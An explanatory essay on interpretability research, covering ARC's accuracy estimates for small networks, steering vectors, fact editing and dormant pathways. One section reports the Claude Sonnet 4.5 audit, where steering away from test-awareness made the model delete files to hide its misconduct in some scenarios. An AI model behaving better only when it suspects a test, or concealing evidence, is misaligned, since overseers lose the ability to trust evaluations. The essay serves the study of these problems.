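ARC's ten-weight network shows how the two standards work in practice. Rescaling its neurons doesn't affect its outputs, so ARC first rescaled them until each new number x enters one neuron as x and the other as −x. The trained network then has the same form as the handmade one, except that some weights aren't exactly 1 or −1. To see why it can still work, take these invented weights, which lie in the range ARC found:

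new h₁ = ReLU(−0.8h₁ + 1.2h₂ + x)

new h₂ = ReLU(1.2h₁ − 0.8h₂ − x)

The network picks the first position if h₁ ends up larger and the second if h₂ does. If the first number, x₀, is positive, the neurons hold x₀ and 0 after reading it. After the second number, x₁, they hold ReLU(x₁ − 0.8x₀) and ReLU(1.2x₀ − x₁). This leaves three possibilities:

- If x₁ is less than 0.8x₀, only h₂ is above zero. The network picks the second position, which is right because x₁ is smaller.
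- If x₁ is more than 1.2x₀, only h₁ is above zero. The network picks the first position, which is right because x₀ is smaller.
- If x₁ lies in between, both are above zero, and h₂ − h₁ = 2x₀ − 2x₁. The network picks the second position exactly when x₁ is smaller than x₀.

A negative first number gives three more possibilities, making six regions. In four of them, the network is right for any weights in this range. In the other two, it is right only if the weights balance, as 0.8 and 1.2 do. If the 1.2 in the second line were 1.21, the difference would be 2.01x₀ − 2x₁, and the network would wrongly pick the second position for the inputs 100 and then 100.3.

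Training balanced the real weights closely enough that mistakes occur only in two thin wedges, one for positive numbers and one for negative numbers, which together span about 1/2,048 of a radian. Pairs drawn from a standard bell curve are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre, so the error rate is that angle divided by the 2π radians in a full circle, or about 1 in 13,000. ARC found this rate with a handful of calculations, far fewer than sampling would need.

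ARC counts the surprise as follows:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign | 4 |
| Which input has the larger multiplier in each of the four safe regions | 4 |
| That the two multipliers agree to 1 part in 2,048 (11 bits) in each of the other two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

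The error rate adds almost nothing to the total, because the calculation gives it nearly exactly. ARC thinks training plausibly applied about 40 bits of optimisation, since it probably had to balance the multipliers. ARC is "relatively comfortable" calling the result full understanding, but nobody has measured how much optimisation training applied. ARC's upper limit is the number of bits in the weights, which would be 320 if each weight used 32 bits.

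Checking every region separately would not work for much deeper networks. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the surprise would soon exceed the size of the network.

### From 32 weights to 432

ARC's next network has four neurons and 32 weights, and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to treat several regions together. They produced two estimates, one requiring more calculation than the other, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They also built an improved version of the network by hand, which is 99.99% accurate. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network than the smaller one.

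The network with 432 weights has too many regions for this approach, so ARC looked for features instead. It found that one neuron holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. Two more track the largest number with one particular recent number left out. This is useful because leaving a number out lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the maximum then drops to the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained one.

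Even so, ARC could not turn what it had learned into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. It couldn't pair most of the trained neurons with neurons in the handmade version, and its descriptions of neurons were approximate, with errors that grew as the neurons became more complicated. In January 2026 it challenged other researchers to find a method that does as well as sampling on this network. To rule out lucky guesses, the method has to succeed on average over many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights.

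Nobody appears to have met the challenge since, though readers of the online forum LessWrong have made some progress. One of them, in *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, described four neurons in terms of the largest number so far, the second-largest and how long ago the largest appeared. The description fitted the activations very closely (R² = 0.992, where 1 is perfect), but the reader called it far from complete by ARC's standards. A second reader in the same thread found that almost any ablation badly hurt the network's performance, and that its activations follow a spiral whose angle indicates a position in the sequence. Someone replied asking for a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, with correlations deduced from the weights rather than observed. The second reader then showed that each step becomes simple arithmetic if you know which neurons are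 above zero, but did not give the estimate. As of 12 November 2026, ARC's blog listed no solution by people or AI systems.

### Wide random networks

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method for estimating the average output of an MLP with random weights without running it on any inputs. An MLP here is a plain network in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer.

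The method, *cumulant propagation*, starts from the known distribution of the inputs and estimates statistics of the activations layer by layer, using each layer's estimates to compute the next. These statistics include averages, variances and higher-order *cumulants*, which describe how several activations vary together. The method's answer is its estimated average at the last layer.

For a network with n neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². ARC's best method takes time proportional to n/ε² for the same order of error, so it is faster at any fixed depth if the layers are wide enough. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) contains the proofs. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Its advantage was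 even greater for rare outputs. With about as much arithmetic as N samples require, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. Sampling can hardly detect probabilities that small with N samples.

ARC did not optimise the code for real hardware, so the method often takes longer than sampling. Its accuracy also gets worse as networks get deeper. The most important limitation is that random weights contain almost no structure to explain. Training can make particular complicated correlations important, and the current method would miss them. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, with the much harder second step still to be done.

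In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest to improve on these methods. ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithm to be mechanistic, but entrants could use any method, including sampling. The first prize round used random networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. Its best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *[Phase 1 write-up] Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes starting with formulas, losing to plain sampling, and then writing an improved sampler that scored 23 times better.

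In *predicting a network without running*, an entrant's account of the round, jamesrahenry describes a team that replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the true value. Even this ideal version would have come only about fifth, so better programming alone would not have made the formulas win. For the second round, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

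### Rare outputs of trained models

For trained language models, the best evidence also favours methods that don't rely on a model's structure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often small transformers would choose a particular word, such as "tree", as the most likely continuation of random text. They picked words with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and measured the true frequencies by running the models about a billion times. Each method had roughly enough computing time for 100,000 runs, so plain sampling would usually never have produced the chosen word.

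The most successful methods used *importance sampling*, which tests inputs that are more likely to produce the rare word and then corrects for the bias. If one kind of input is 1,000 times as common in the test as in normal use, each "tree" it produces counts as a thousandth of an occurrence.

The best method based on activations splits each activation vector near the end of the model into two parts, one of which points towards "tree". It then combines the first part from every input with the second part from every other, which turns 1,000 inputs into a million artificial ones. Some of these may produce "tree" even if none of the originals did. The method beat plain sampling but not importance sampling.

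The method works well only if the two parts are independent. The researchers made them uncorrelated, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this is a weaker condition and can leave the estimates biased. Suppose the model outputs "tree" only when both parts have high values, and no single input produces both. The method could still combine a high value from one input with a high value from another, and so predict an output that never occurs.

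These experiments show that a researcher can predict rare outputs better than another researcher without understanding the model better. They don't refute the matching sampling principle, because the method had no explanation of the models to work with. Hilton acknowledges that the method used only the models' final layers, and that the line between the two kinds of method is blurry, since importance sampling used gradients, which depend on the weights.

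### Can a good estimate come without understanding?

Two teams in ARC's contest independently found that multiplying a formula's answer by about 0.992 made it three times more accurate. According to jamesrahenry, nobody can explain why. ARC's random contexts don't rule out such tricks, because the same number works across many random networks. ARC evidently doesn't take a better score as proof of understanding. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offer a separate prize for the method that most improves understanding, and say that ARC is less interested in finely tuned constants and in opaque code optimised by language models.

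For very rare events, beating sampling can be even easier. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion. With 100,000 runs, sampling has an expected squared error of about 10⁻¹⁴. Always answering "zero" has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10,000 times smaller. The principle does rule this answer out, because it covers every value of ε and sampling becomes more accurate than "zero" after a billion runs. With fewer runs, though, ignoring the danger gives the lower error. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by scoring estimates with a measure better suited to very small probabilities.

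Someone can also understand something important about a network without being able to estimate its accuracy. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that their bracket-closing model would make mistakes on very long lists, but their account didn't include an error rate. By ARC's standard, an account like theirs is inadequate until it yields a good estimate of accuracy. That seems too strict, since an engineer who knows which inputs are dangerous can avoid them without knowing the exact rate.

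Hilton defends the standard because it ties explanations to a use. He asks what an explanation is good for if it doesn't help anyone estimate anything. This is a good reason to want mechanistic estimates, but a weaker one to call them understanding. Hilton himself says that "explanation" may be a poor word for something that only an algorithm may be able to use, which raises the separate question of whether a person has to be able to follow an explanation.

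### What an average leaves open

The matching sampling principle limits the average error over contexts, so an estimator can meet it and still be completely wrong in a few of them. Suppose a network outputs 0 and 1 equally often in almost every context but always outputs 1 in one context out of 100,000. With a budget of 10,000 runs, the principle allows an average squared error of 0.000025. An estimator that estimates 0 in the unusual context, where a single run would give the right answer, adds only 0.00001 to the average, so it can still meet the principle.

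ARC can't require accuracy in every context, because a context could itself be a complicated program chosen after the explanation was fixed. The estimator would then have to analyse that program with no help. ARC instead plans to search for dangerous kinds of input while training the network, and to estimate the probability of catastrophe on those. This would help only if the search included the right kinds of input.

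An average error rate also depends on the inputs it covers. The figure of 1 in 13,000 applies to numbers drawn from a bell curve. If someone used the ten-weight network to compare prices that always differed by less than 1 part in 2,048, it would be wrong about half the time. They could predict this from the account of the wedges behind the estimate, because that account covers every pair of numbers, but not from the error rate alone.

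Researchers don't have an exact description of the inputs to large models. For example, analysing a model's weights won't reveal how many people will ask it for help with homework. The overview of ARC's work allows such facts to be learned from samples, because nobody has optimised the world to fool its observers, whereas training may have produced a model that fools its observers. The harder task is to find the structure that training creates and use it in an estimate. ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example, and the overview says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

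## Does control over a network show that it is understood?

If an engineer swaps the output scores of ARC's handmade two-neuron network and it then points to the larger number, as she expected, she seems to have confirmed her explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general argument, which uses Woodward's account of explanation as a test. If a feature or circuit causes a behaviour, changing it should change the behaviour predictably, so an intervention can help distinguish a mechanism from a mere correlation.

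A successful intervention shows that a part can affect a behaviour, but not that it does so when nobody intervenes. A person can stop a car by blocking its exhaust pipe, but this reveals little about how drivers normally stop.

Control also comes in different strengths. Suppose an engineer adds a vector to a spam filter's activations because she thinks it stands for "invoice" and will let more invoices through. She might achieve any of these:

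- *An effect*: more invoices get through.
- *A specific effect*: more invoices get through, as she predicted, and nothing else changes, so the filter still catches as many scams.
- *A general effect*: the same holds for new kinds of input, such as invoices in a language she never tested.

The effect of an intervention on a network is, by itself, weak evidence that the network is understood, because many wrong explanations predict the same effect. A specific effect rules out more of them. If the effect has also held up across many kinds of new input, a researcher has some grounds for relying on it with the next kind.

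### Building a steering vector

Most attempts to control language models from the inside use steering vectors. The simplest recipe, which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, call *difference-in-means*, has four steps:

1. Collect two sets of texts that differ in one respect, for example texts that describe a test and texts that describe ordinary use.
2. Run the model on all of them and record its activations at one layer.
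3. Average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other to get the vector v.
4. While the model processes a new text, replace the activations h at that layer with h + αv.

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α pushes the model away from whatever v stands for. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (4, 1) on the texts about tests and (1, 2) on the others. Then v is (3, −1). If the layer holds (2, 2) on a new text and α is −0.5, steering changes the activations to (0.5, 2.5). Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same.

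Averaging removes much of the variation within each set but keeps every difference between the two sets, intended or not. If the texts about tests are also more formal, v will partly encode formality, and subtracting it may make the model's output less formal as well as less suspicious.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic ran it on 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit wrongdoing, such as deleting evidence. It took no misaligned (harmful or dishonest) actions, but more than 80% of its answers included a remark that the situation looked like a test. The researchers wanted to know whether it would behave as well if it treated the scenarios as real.

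Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an experiment in which researchers chose fourteen vectors that might represent the model's awareness of being tested, then steered the model away from each in turn, at every token. Ten of the vectors were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The researchers made each of the other four from a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", by subtracting the activations at the end of one prompt from those at the end of the other.

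All fourteen vectors made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. In one scenario, company emails available to the model indicated that an upcoming scan might expose its misconduct, and that a maintenance window would let it delete the files without leaving a record. Without steering, it refused to delete anything. When the researchers steered it away from a "testing" vector, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

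Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sums up the result as a rise from 0% to roughly 8%, and reports that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts. The 8% is for that vector, and most of the others produced rates of 0% or between 1% and 5%. Even the highest rate was below the roughly 11% that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached without steering.

The researchers used a classifier to exclude garbled answers, since strong steering can make a model write nonsense. They also steered with ten random sparse autoencoder features, scaled to the same size as the others. The random features reduced talk of tests less and caused no misaligned actions, so the misbehaviour was not just an effect of disturbing the model strongly.

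A comparison with random features can't rule out that a vector combines awareness of tests with a tendency to behave ethically. Subtracting such a vector would make the model behave worse even if its beliefs about being tested had no influence on its conduct. Anthropic couldn't rule this out but thought it unlikely, because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. That is only partly reassuring, since a model that has learned to behave especially well in tests may activate its tendency to behave ethically whenever a prompt mentions tests. Another reason for doubt is that the answer in which the model deleted the files contained no reasoning about whether to delete them. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action, or may have impaired its reasoning.

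There is some evidence that these features also matter without steering. The researchers checked whether the features' activations could distinguish good conduct from bad in 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the activations did so only slightly better than chance. The features therefore explain at most a small part of why the model behaves well in one case and badly in another.

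The audit is good evidence that activations related to testing can influence the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how. Anthropic writes that it does not yet understand the mechanism, and suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Google DeepMind praises the work but classes it as control rather than understanding.

The effect was not very general either. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the same kind of steering raised the number of misaligned actions from zero to one or a few, and in scenarios about financial crime the number stayed at zero. Anthropic repeated the exercise on its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. According to Tim Hua, an outside researcher who had run similar experiments, steering again reduced talk of tests but had little effect on misaligned actions. Hua guesses that Opus 4.5 relied less on thoughts of being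 tested because Anthropic had trained it on ordinary chats with similar themes, in which a user's problem had a convenient but unethical solution. He may well be right, but nobody could have deduced this from the vector that worked on Sonnet 4.5.

The question remains open for newer models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could detect awareness of testing in the activations of six open models, and that steering could change how much the models talked about being tested. Anthropic found that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more than its predecessors, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

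### Good control without understanding

If control required understanding, people who work on a model's activations should control it better than people who know nothing about them. AxBench tested this on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. For each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Wu and colleagues combined these with a harmonic mean, so an answer that scored zero on any of them scored zero overall.

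Most of the methods were also tested on how well they detect a concept in a text. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Detection (0.5–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (further training of all the weights; smaller model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
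| LoRA (trains a small addition to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one vector to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe (a simple classifier of activations) | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting controlled the models best, and it requires no knowledge of their activations. Fine-tuning came next, and it doesn't require knowing what the weights do. Controlling a network well therefore doesn't show that someone understands it.

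The linear probe results suggest a second gap, between detection and control. The probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for producing one. Knowing which activations accompany a behaviour evidently doesn't tell a researcher which ones to change. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) examined this gap in the smaller Gemma model. When the model chose between two output formats, a single direction in the activations revealed its choice and could also be used to reverse it. But for making things up, the direction that detected the behaviour was almost at right angles to the one that controlled it.

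Later work has improved steering's scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA on AxBench if researchers use labelled examples to select and label the features. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) first examined what a prompt does to a model's activations and found that popular steering methods do not reproduce it faithfully. It then introduced a method that adjusts the strength of steering at each token. This method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench, though prompting remained better for more complex instructions. In this case, some knowledge of how prompts work led to better control. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out that comparisons of steering with fine-tuning are still scarce.

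AxBench penalises a method that makes answers irrelevant or clumsy, but it doesn't measure other side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured eleven kinds of side effect on newer steering methods, again with Gemma 2 models. Stronger steering generally caused more of them, and no method beat prompting once the researchers weighed side effects against success.

Two vectors with the same purpose can also have different side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports on two methods for reducing one type of hallucination in a Llama model. One also reduced a second type, while the other made it worse. If both vectors had isolated the same cause and nothing else, their side effects should have been the same.

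Developers may be able to predict the side effects of steering without explaining them. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) sets out a procedure for measuring how steering one behaviour affects each of 67 behaviours. A developer could learn from the resulting table that a vector for politeness, say, also makes a model agree too readily. But the table would support forecasts only for prompts similar to those used in the measurements.

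### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

Researchers can also control a model by changing its weights. A natural approach is to find where the model stores a fact and edit the weights there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights that is much less capable than current ones.

They located facts with a method called *causal tracing*:

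1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In this example it gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the words "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Leave the noise in place, restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers, and see how far the probability recovers.

If restoring certain layers brings "Seattle" back, those layers seem to carry the fact. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts this way. They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights in one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

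ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. This was unexpected, because edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing had located the fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages slightly overstate the result, because when nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

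Hase and colleagues think tracing answers a different question, not that it is wrong. Tracing may correctly show where a fact is stored even when a change elsewhere overrides it, because later layers combine what earlier ones contribute. Many studies had confirmed a claim about where something is stored by editing that place and observing the expected change. That change is weak support for the claim if edits elsewhere would have worked just as well.

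### Dormant pathways

An intervention can even succeed by way of a part that the network never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that receives a number x and outputs the same number. It has three neurons:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = (0 × h₁) + (2 × h₂) + (1 × h₃)

Only h₃ carries the number to the output. The neuron h₁ is *disconnected*, because it changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The neuron h₂ is *dormant*, because it is always 0, but changing it would change the output.

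Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and then on 5, so that the neurons hold (1, 0, 1) in the first run and (5, 0, 5) in the second. If she copies h₃ from the second run into the first, the output changes from 1 to 5, as it should. She can also patch a mixture of neurons, such as the sum of h₁ and h₂, by setting the sum to its value in the second run and keeping the difference between h₁ and h₂ from the first. The sum has to be 5 and the difference 1, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2, while h₃ still holds 1. The output is (2 × 2) + 1, which is also 5.

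This works for every pair of inputs. A researcher who tried only the second patch would conclude that h₁ and h₂ together carry the number, although neither affects the output in normal use. The patch uses information from the disconnected neuron to activate the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues think there are many places in large models where patching a direction can change behavior even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 activations but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its activations are disconnected from its output. For the indirect-object task, they used an algorithm to search one such layer for a direction that would make the model act as if the two names in the sentence had swapped places. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%.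 Yet patching the entire layer slightly increased the preference, and it would be odd for one part of a layer to carry a signal that the whole layer doesn't. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

They also found a direction that passed the same check in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. Patching along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and by 127.5% without the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues therefore don't reject this kind of patching, but they want evidence beyond its effect on the output. They also showed that edits to a model's weights can work through dormant pathways, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in the wrong layers.

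Several AxBench researchers had earlier helped develop the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), they deny that these results are illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a correct direction will usually have a disconnected part. When they apply the check to h₃ in the three-neuron network, the patched output drops from 5 to 1.8, so the check would classify h₃ as an illusion too.

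That calculation isn't quite fair, because removing the disconnected part of a direction shortens the vector, and the reply uses the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with vectors of standard length, which gives exactly 5. But the misleading mixture of h₁ and h₂ also gives 5 on this calculation, so the check can't separate the good direction from the bad one in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial here, since changing the axes swaps the roles of the two directions. In a real model, they say, such a change would mix activations from different components.

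The two teams also interpret the GPT-2 result differently. The patch that reduced the preference by 46.7% changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which the reply calls a failure to find any relevant structure. A large percentage reduction can be trivial when the original preference is small. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the answer stays the same. The original preference in GPT-2 was about 33 to 1, so nearly halving it is not trivial. Makelov and colleagues add that several components may share a task, and that three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

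Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues searched for a separate direction for each pair of facts. Many directions could make a model return one particular answer, so Wu and colleagues ask researchers to search with many examples and then test the direction on others, to check that its effect is general. This is sensible because it would expose a direction that fits only one pair, but it would not expose the mixture of h₁ and h₂, which works on every input.

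Such interventions can be defended with a more modest claim. Wu and colleagues say that an algorithm with a perfect score faithfully explains how the network behaves under the interventions performed. Dormant pathways are no objection to someone who claims only this and uses the explanation only to predict and manipulate outputs in the same way. On this view, the researcher who patches h₁ and h₂ makes no mistake as long as she says only what the patch will do.

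Two recent papers hold that a claim about mechanism needs more evidence than successful control. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes a "control handle", which steering can identify, from a variable that the model uses to compute its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites Makelov and colleagues to support a similar view, that steering is evidence of causal influence but is not an explanation by itself.

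The difference matters in practice, even in a network with three neurons. Suppose an engineer wants to make the network smaller. If she trusts the patch on h₁ and h₂, she will keep those two neurons and delete h₃, and the network will then output 0 for every input. She could have deleted h₁ and h₂ instead without changing the output, but to see that, she has to know which neuron carries the number when nobody intervenes.

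## Does a person have to be able to follow the explanation?

A reader can use the account of ARC's handmade two-neuron network without a computer. Someone who knows that the network tracks the difference between two numbers can see at once that adding 5 to both will never change its answer. This makes the account *intelligible* by the test that Chirimuuta borrowed from the philosopher Henk de Regt. Intelligibility depends on the person as well as the theory, since someone who doesn't know algebra may not be able to follow the same account. For de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon only if they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, so an explanation that nobody can follow provides no understanding, however well it predicts.

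### Explanatory optimism

If understanding requires a person, interpretability can succeed only if people can understand what networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the conjecture that people can do this the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, which they state in terms of concepts. A network may use concepts that people already have, or unfamiliar ones that people can learn with effort or a good translation, as happened when researchers relabelled the numbers in the networks that multiply on a clock face. The conjecture may fail if a network uses *alien concepts*, which matter to its computation but which no person could ever grasp.

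The strong version of the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence if it belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". The weak version is that they can understand most of it. Both versions assume that people have plenty of time, concise explanations and memory aids.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field depends on at least the weak version. If most of a network's concepts were alien, researchers could not say what its parts do, and it is unclear how they could proceed. Disproving the weak version should therefore make them reconsider what they work on. If the principle is true, people could learn whatever machines discover by interpreting the machines, and would not have to live in a world built on knowledge that no person has.

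Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for the principle and leave the complexity class undefined. They hope for something like the result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. But a person with enough paper and time could simulate a language model by doing its arithmetic by hand, without understanding it any better. A proof would have to show that people can also find a description they can reason with.

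The principle also concerns the kinds of concept a network uses, not how many. A network could use only familiar concepts and still combine them in more ways than anyone could track. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* raises this worry about models that take up a terabyte. Potts answers similar doubts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) by comparing networks to living things. He argues that networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists are undaunted by their harder task. He is right that researchers have better access to networks than biologists have to cells. But people designed only the training procedure, not the weights, and no one person in biology has to be able to answer every question about a cell.

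### Explanations for an algorithm

ARC doesn't require an explanation that people can follow. It expects networks to contain mathematical structures far too complex for people to understand fully. The explanations it wants would be written in a formal language, and could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate, for example, the probability of a catastrophic output. ARC contrasts its goal, full understanding by an algorithm, with that of almost all other interpretability researchers, who seek partial understanding by people. It calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but says it may not be "interpretability".

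Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes two bets behind this plan in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained essentially every surprising result of this kind. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians found and explained their phenomena by hand. Gradient descent finds the behaviour of networks, so it might be able to find the explanations too. Christiano thinks the second bet has a less than even chance of being right, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

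If ARC succeeds, people will need to understand the algorithm but not the explanations it takes as input. Similarly, mathematicians sometimes accept a proof too long to read if a program they trust has checked every step. But ARC's estimates are weaker than proofs. If an explanation omits a connection between parts of the network, the estimate may be far too low, and someone who can't read the explanation can't notice the omission. People could test the algorithm by comparing its estimates with measured frequencies, but not for the very rare catastrophes that most concern ARC.

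### Hidden structure

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao sets the goal of fully understanding how networks work. A commenter on the essay asked what this would mean and argued that people could not achieve it in any strong sense.

Full understanding might mean that one person can answer any question about a network without relying on another system. The commenter considers this impossible because the world is very detailed, networks absorb much of that detail, and no person can hold it all.

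A weaker aim is for the person to answer one question at a time, looking up the relevant parts of the network and taking as long as they need. But to be certain of even one answer, they would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the network invalidates it.

Suppose an engineer finds a part of a spam filter that lets through messages from known suppliers. She can study that part alone to show that it works. To show that the filter never blocks a known supplier, she also has to check that nothing in the rest of the filter overrides that part, such as a few neurons that react to messages dated 29 February.

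This is a convincing argument that she has to take the whole network into account, but not that she has to hold it all in her head. The proofs about networks that pick the largest of four numbers cover 16.8 million sequences, and a reader can follow them without thinking about each one. She could also check the filter one part at a time and write down the results. The difficulty is that parts may matter only in combination. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, but there are about 67 million ways to choose a set of them, so Wang and colleagues could test only some. Notes won't help her with this many combinations unless the network has some regularity that lets one argument cover many of them. Nobody has found such a regularity for a whole large language model.

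### Giving up certainty

The commenter then considers whether a person could instead give a good *heuristic argument*, which falls short of proof but is much more reliable than the results of less ambitious methods. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but now thinks self-repair and negative heads make it hard in practice.

GPT-2 small has both, since its backup name movers are a form of self-repair. A researcher who had found only the ordinary name movers could reasonably predict that ablating them would stop the model from giving the right name. She would be wrong because of the backup heads, which she hadn't examined.

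ARC's small networks are a fairer test because little in them can be overlooked. Using arguments that people can follow, ARC could estimate accuracy well for the network with 32 weights but not for the one with 432. ARC expects a good estimate for the larger network to require a mainly algorithmic method. It also points out that large language models can easily do the tasks these small networks do, so fully understanding a language model practically requires understanding networks like these first.

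Some heuristic arguments work. Gao and colleagues predicted that very long lists would mislead their bracket-closing model without having to explain the rest of it. So people who give up certainty can still find some of a network's weaknesses, but they can't say they have found them all.

### Asking another model

AI systems can examine far more of a network than a person can and report what they find. Researchers first used language models to label the features of sparse autoencoders, which were too numerous for people to label. The labels were often too neat. *The Story So Far*, a history of the field for general readers, describes how a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025) proposes training AI assistants specifically for interpretability.

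Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to describe the activations of Anthropic's Claude models in words. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbaliser* receives the activations at one token and writes a description of them.
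2. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activations.

Training adjusts both to make the reproduction more accurate. The researchers score it as follows:

reconstruction score = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reproduction scores 1, and these autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score does not measure whether the descriptions are readable or true. To make them readable, the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the texts.

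The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model began answering in Russian, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some of the training data paired messages translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data.

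They also tested whether the descriptions matter causally. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyming couplet, the description suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and used the difference as a steering vector. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

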